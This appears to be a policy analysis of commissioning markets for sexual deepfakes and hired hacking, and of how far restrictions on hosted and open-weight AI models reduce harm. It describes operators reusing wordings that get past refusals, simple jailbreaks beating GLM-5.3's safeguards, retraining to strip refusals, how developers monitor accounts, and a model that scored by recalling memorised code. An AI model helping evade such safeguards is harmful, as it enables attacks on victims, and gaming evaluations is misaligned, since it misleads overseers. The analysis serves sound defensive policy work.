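A market can work even when most sellers refuse a job, because a buyer only has to keep looking until one agrees. Volkert and Ajder found such a market for pornography on freelance sites.

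Police can make that search dangerous. Suppose g sellers are genuine, p are undercover officers and the rest are cheats. A requester who picks sellers at random, and keeps trying until one delivers or makes an arrest, meets an officer first with probability

p / (p + g)

The number of sellers who cheat doesn't change a persistent customer's risk of arrest, because a cheated customer loses money and time but can keep looking. Only three of the 27 email hacking services that Mirian and colleagues contacted got into an account. If police had added three fake services of their own, a persistent customer would have had a 50% chance of being arrested before finding a real hacker. On a forum with 200 genuine deepfake operators, three police-run accounts would create a risk of only about 1.5%.

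Real requesters don't choose sellers at random, and reviews might help them avoid police as well as scammers. Even so, stings should deter people most where genuine sellers are scarce. This is reassuring about biological weapons, for which researchers have found no sellers, but much less so about sexual deepfakes.

Operators take the same kind of risk with each new customer, as Hugh Nelson's arrest showed. Requesters also face a risk from genuine operators, who know what they ordered and could later use it to blackmail them or offer it to the police in return for a lighter sentence. Nobody has measured how often either happens.

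### A commissioned cyberattack, step by step

In a simple threat model, one attacker uses an AI system to do harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about the safeguards for its Astra model, names two routes to severe cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. In a commissioned attack, at least one of the malicious people, the buyer, doesn't use the model.

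Suppose the owner of a small company wants a competitor's customer list and knows nothing about hacking. The owner posts a vague request on a forum, and an operator replies privately and asks for $2,000. The forum's administrators hold the money in escrow. The operator uses an AI model to research the competitor's staff and build a fake login page, then breaks into the company's systems and copies the list. The owner confirms delivery, the administrators release the money, and the owner starts calling the customers.

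| Step | Who could detect it | What makes detection hard |
|---|---|---|
| The requester looks for a hacker | Police or researchers who read the forum, or an undercover seller | The public request may be vague |
| The venue connects the two and holds the money | Its administrators, or police who seize its records | The administrators profit from the trade |
| The operator prepares the attack with a model | The developer, if the model is hosted | Much of the work looks like ordinary programming, and nobody monitors an open-weight model at home |
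| The operator breaks in | The competitor's security staff or email provider | A login with a stolen password can look normal |
| The requester pays | A cryptocurrency exchange, or analysts who trace the payment | The payment doesn't show what it was for |
| The requester uses the list | The competitor or its customers | They may not connect the calls with a break-in |

The model's developer can see only the operator, so checking every account holder's identity would reveal nothing about the owner who ordered the attack. But an operator with many customers may leave a clearer trail than someone who attacks once. An account used to prepare break-ins at a bakery, a law firm and an ex-wife's home should look odd if the developer compares conversations instead of judging each one separately. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of high-risk users in roughly this way.

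Operators can also learn from one job to the next. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A requester who makes one attempt would usually fail, but an operator who finds a wording that works can reuse it for every customer until OpenAI notices.

The requester is most exposed before and after the attack. The operator may live on another continent and have no connection to the victim, but the owner competes with the victim and suddenly knows whom to call. An investigator could identify the owner without technical evidence by asking who would benefit. This suggests that ordinary detective work will often find the requester more easily than the operator, at least when the requester has a personal or commercial motive.

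Arresting the owner would probably prevent few other attacks, while arresting a busy operator could prevent dozens. The threat model should therefore include an estimate of how many customers each operator serves. Tests of whether novices can hack or whether a model can help an expert don't measure this.

### Whether agents make the operator unnecessary

The company owner in this example has only a "high level desired goal", so OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks comes close to describing a model that could replace the hired hacker. OpenAI decided on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached that level. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had announced that OpenAI couldn't rule this out. In one expert-led test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands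 on the computer when the browser opened a file.

Many targets don't require anything so advanced. RAND's tests of Claude Code suggest that publicly available agents are already good enough to attack some undefended systems. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to need malicious code from better programmers even to exploit known flaws. An agent can now write and run that code on demand. In one case, an agent also saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had left behind on the same target.

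Agents could change the operator's role in three ways, and different jobs may go different ways.

Requesters could make the outputs themselves instead of paying an operator. The threat model would then no longer need to include operators, and it would again make sense to assess what a novice can do with AI. The developer of a hosted agent would also see the requester directly, which it can't do when an operator takes the order.

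Agents could let operators serve more customers. An operator who spends four hours on each order can complete ten in a 40-hour week, but could complete 40 if an agent did everything except an hour of checking. With enough customers, the number of victims could quadruple without any more operators. OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks fits this case fairly well, because removing "bottlenecks to scaling" is a danger whatever the user's skill.

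Operators could also move to harder work and leave the easy jobs to self-service tools. Requesters would then hire operators only for tasks that AI agents still did badly, and tests of how much AI helps skilled people would matter most.

The deepfake evidence is consistent with people using self-service tools for easy jobs and paying operators for harder ones. The nudify sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted in 2026 had over 40 million visitors a month, while the video section of MrDeepFakes, where operators made custom videos, had only 830 paid requests in late 2023. Visits aren't purchases, and the dates differ, but the gap is so wide that self-service tools must produce far more of the simple images than operators do.

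There is less evidence that each deepfake operator now serves more customers. Nobody has tracked operators' completed orders over time. The busiest sellers on MrDeepFakes may have received more orders because customers preferred a familiar name, not because better software let them work faster.

Requests on MrDeepFakes were still growing in late 2023, so self-service apps also hadn't ended commissioning by then. The apps may have taken some customers, with the loss hidden by growing interest in deepfakes. The line between easy and hard work also keeps moving, and people can probably now use self-service tools for some of the jobs they would have commissioned in 2023.

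Hired hacking may not follow the same path. Anyone can use a nudify site, but the strongest hacking agents are hosted models with safeguards. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. Even if an agent could do the whole job, a requester might still pay an operator for concealment as well as skill, because typing the order into a hosted model shows the developer who wants the attack.

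Operators could also start selling access instead of expertise. A customer who could instruct the agent without help would still value a stolen account or a reliable way around the model's refusals. That customer would need a supplier, but the supplier might know very little about hacking. Sellers of criminal chatbots already do something similar when they resell commercial models.

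## What restricting access to models still achieves

An operator can sell access to a model only if other people have trouble getting it. Developers and websites restrict access in four main ways, and each stops different people.

| Restriction | Whom it stops | What an operator can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and monitoring on a hosted model | People using that model for something its developer forbids | Use an open-weight model, or find a wording that works |
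| Identity checks and trusted-access schemes | People who can't get an approved account | Get one account and serve other people with it |
| Delaying or withholding a model's weights | People who want to run or change the model unsupervised | Wait for a similar model from another developer |
| Removing models from hosting sites | People who haven't already downloaded them | Keep a copy |

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up monitoring and account bans. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which people with the weights can often undo easily. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, notes that even a model that resists cleverly worded requests loses this protection when people run it themselves.

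Operators who make sexual deepfakes mostly use open-weight models, so restrictions on hosted models mainly affect requesters who would otherwise make the images themselves. Hackers seem to prefer hosted models, so in hacking markets the same restrictions can affect operators too.

### When blocked requesters turn to operators

Suppose people make 100 harmful outputs in a month. Requesters make 60 on hosted models, and operators make 40 on open-weight models. The developers of the hosted models then block all 60. If requesters order half of the blocked outputs from operators instead, operators make 30 more and the total is 70. The developers can truthfully say that they stopped every attempt on their models, but the number of harmful outputs has fallen by 30% rather than 60%.

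These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works with real ones. Let h be the share of outputs that people make on hosted models, b the share of those that developers block, and s the share of blocked requesters who get the output some other way. Then

fall in harmful outputs = h × b × (1 − s)

In the example, the fall is 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 30%. If developers block only 90% of attempts, the fall is 27%. If they block every attempt, but 90% of blocked requesters find another supplier, the fall is only 6%.

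Operators don't fulfill every request. Cui and colleagues could match an answer to only 22.6% of requests on the free 4chan board. If the 30 requesters went there and got answers at that rate, they would get about seven outputs, and the total would fall by 53%. On Civitai, where requesters paid out on 84% of bounties, they would get about 25, and the total would fall by 35%.

Operators may also lack the time to make more outputs. If they could make only ten more a month, the total would be 50. They would then probably raise their prices, which might drive away some of their original customers.

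The Grok episode suggests that this limit can matter a lot. Grok made an estimated 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, or about 270,000 a day, while the 4chan board received about 410 requests a day. The comparison is rough, because one person can make hundreds of images with Grok and some of them may have been fairly mild. Still, the board's operators could have replaced at most a tiny part of Grok's output. Nudification apps could have replaced much more and are the more likely substitute for a simple still image, so s has to include people who switch to an app.

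Researchers could estimate h by running a source detector, like the one Cui and colleagues used, on images that victims report. Using images from a single forum would bias the estimate, since operators are probably overrepresented there. Developers know how many requests they refuse but not how many harmful ones get through, so outside testers would have to help estimate b.

The hardest number to find is s, because a developer can't see what people do after it blocks them. When a developer tightens a hosted model's filters on a known date, researchers could count requests on forums and visits to nudification sites in the following weeks, using a method like Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's. They would also need to know how many requests operators fulfilled. If police seized an operator's order book, it might show whether new customers had arrived just after the change. Nobody took these measurements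 when Google banned deepfake training on Colab.

### How far open-weight models trail

Restricting hosted models achieves much more when open-weight models can't do the job. In that case h is 1 and s is close to 0, so the fall in harmful outputs is nearly as large as the share that developers block. How often this happens depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, and the best measurements of that lag are for hacking.

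AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest 18 suited a technical person with little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight required more than ten years' experience. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. One attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each open-weight model, AISI then looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

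GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the networks less weight because it has fewer of them. The networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The open-weight models were cheaper to run. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on short tasks that both models always solved. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28 a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and an operator might pay more or less.

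AISI didn't try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. An operator who spends months with one model may learn to get better results from it, which would make the real gap smaller.

Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. For AI in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. For sexual deepfakes, the gap hardly matters, because open-weight image models are already good enough for most orders.

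When the best models are improving quickly, a model that is a few months behind can still be much less capable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights. The testers gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The leading closed models turned an average of 20 of these flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, but Kimi K3 managed none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading models reached step 28.5, although Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer couldn't have got the same results.

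The Decoder suggested that distillation, training one model on another's outputs, may explain Kimi K3's weak results. If a hosted model refuses to write attacks, a model trained on its answers will have few examples of them in its training data. Refusals on hosted models might therefore also delay the ability to write attacks in the open-weight models that operators use. This is a hypothesis, and any delay was short.

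In an update dated 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and the model did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Neither model could complete AISI's hardest network. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two of OpenAI's hosted models, again with their safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest network to date in every completed run.

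An operator who wants to attack a well-protected company therefore still has good reason to use a hosted model. Most commissioned hacking probably isn't that ambitious. Getting into an email account with a fake login page takes far less ability than breaking into Zero Energy. Restricting the strongest models therefore does more to protect banks and power companies than to protect a woman whose ex-husband hires a hacker.

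The models' size also makes them hard for operators to run. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need 1,400 gigabytes, far more than fits on the home graphics cards that deepfake operators use. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, has 320 billion parameters and would need 160 gigabytes at the same compression. Most hackers would have to rent computers or pay a company that runs the model for customers. Those companies could watch for misuse, as the developer of a hosted model does, but a hacker can look for a company that doesn't.

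### What a skilled operator could get out of an open-weight model

Tests of a model as released may underestimate what an operator could do after retraining it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight language model gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers examined this by training the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

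"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who still couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which cut refusals almost to zero without harming its other abilities. They then trained one version further on biology and another on hacking.

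The biology version improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused, but the hacking version barely improved. Both still performed worse overall than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its High risk level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the retrained model did not reach High in either area.

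This estimate of an operator's resources is generous for a commissioning market, since someone who trains LoRAs for a few dollars is unlikely to have a million to spend. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly little training data and simple software tools, so a determined group might have done better. Also, only one person needs to remove a model's refusals, because they can share the modified model with every other operator.

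The study is now more useful for its method than for its reassuring result. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued, and that many small advances could add up to the same outcome.

By the autumn of 2026, an operator could get serious help with hacking without retraining a model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but they failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but an outside test is consistent with their findings. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen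 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none and completed three, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

Some of these scores may overstate how well GLM-5.3 would do on private software it has never seen. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source software and had the model look for them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. Closed models also did this.

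There is less new evidence about biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, but this doesn't show that its answers would help anyone make a weapon.

### Accounts that serve other people

Identity checks can screen operators, but requesters don't need accounts of their own. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before they can use the models best at hacking. Someone who registers could then take orders from people who would never have been approved.

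Suppose 20 dishonest operators, who would each have served ten customers, apply to such a scheme and its checks stop 19 of them. The 190 customers of those 19 can all look for the one operator who got in. If an AI agent does most of the work, that operator may be able to serve many of them, so the scheme may prevent fewer than 190 of the 200 orders.

An operator can share a password, pass on other people's questions, or do the whole job and deliver only the result. A developer has a reasonable chance of noticing a shared password, because people log in from different places and use the account at odd hours. The developer is much less likely to notice an operator who does the whole job, because all the requests come from one approved person.

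Checks therefore need to consider the customers' customers, but a developer can't forbid all work for other people. Security firms are paid to break into their clients' networks with permission, and trusted-access schemes exist partly for them. A developer would do better to ask for evidence that the target's owner has agreed to the attack. That wouldn't work in every case, because a researcher looking for flaws in widely used free software has no single owner to ask.

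Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 partly covers operators who sell a model's outputs to others. According to TechInformed, some businesses that offer the model to others must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Companies that use it only internally are exempt, provided they don't make the model, its abilities or its outputs available to outsiders. An operator who sells finished work wouldn't qualify. The terms seem meant to serve Moonshot's business rather than to prevent misuse, and a criminal would ignore them, but a developer could use a similar agreement to require resellers to check their own customers.

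### Whether restrictions buy time and raise prices

People who favour restrictions can point to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and made available only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, so the defenders had a head start of less than five months.

Finding a flaw protects users only once they receive the repair. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study repairs that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out how to attack people still using the old version. Software companies could make better use of any future head start by shortening the delay between publishing a repair and sending it out.

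Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would also hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues could still get past those safeguards with simple techniques, so the delay did little to stop operators, though the security partners who tested the model may have learned something useful.

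A developer can also try to weaken a model before releasing it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's three networks. The version before weakening may have done even better. It is unclear whether an operator could train the lost ability back in. Wallace and colleagues found it hard to make gpt-oss a better hacker, but restoring a skill may be easier than teaching a new one.

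The evidence that restrictions raise prices is mixed. A hacker who has to switch to an open-weight model gets the ability of an older model but, according to AISI's figures, pays less for it. If a free hosted model refuses to make a sexual deepfake, the person who wants it might pay an app a few cents for a still image, or pay an operator much more for a custom video. A few cents is hardly a deterrent, but the price of a custom video probably deters some people, especially teenagers.

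Some people doubt that the extra time is worth much. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had made the debate about restricting closed ones irrelevant. That was slightly too early, since Kimi K3 still couldn't produce a complete attack on Chrome a month later, but the claim looked much more accurate by September.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) goes further. Weeks after GLM-5.3 was released, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and concluded that even a leak of Mythos in April would have accelerated existing risks rather than created a new kind. By the end of October, after a wave of serious flaws had become known, Lambert largely stood by this conclusion but was "nervous about it".

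The few quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weaker evidence than Lambert suggests. Defenders had already spent months using a similar model to fix flaws, and they wouldn't have had that help in April, so the quiet can't show that delaying the release was unnecessary. It does count against the most alarming predictions about what would happen once criminals had such a model.

### Whether honest users pay for it

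Restrictions can also burden honest users while operators carry on as before. This complaint is strongest in security work, where attackers and defenders need much the same help. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself, according to The Decoder. A criminal with a stolen account may have a better model than a large company, and a small firm that can't pass a registration check may have to use a weaker model than both.

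Open-weight models have other legitimate uses that a ban on releasing them would prevent. AISI mentions keeping private data in-house, adapting a model to a particular job, and safety research that needs access to the weights. A company that runs an open-weight model also doesn't have to worry that the developer will change or withdraw it.

The complaint is much weaker for sexual deepfakes. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need to undress a stranger in a photograph, so honest users lose very little when a hosted model refuses. Adult performers who want pictures of themselves do lose something, but a developer could let them prove who they are. Even if every determined requester went to an operator, refusals would still stop people who act on impulse, and the Grok figures suggest there are many of them.

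Civitai's removal of AI models of real people gives some support to both sides of the debate over restricting access. Honest hobbyists lost their fan art, and experienced users saved copies of thousands of the models, but casual visitors lost an easy source of celebrity likenesses.
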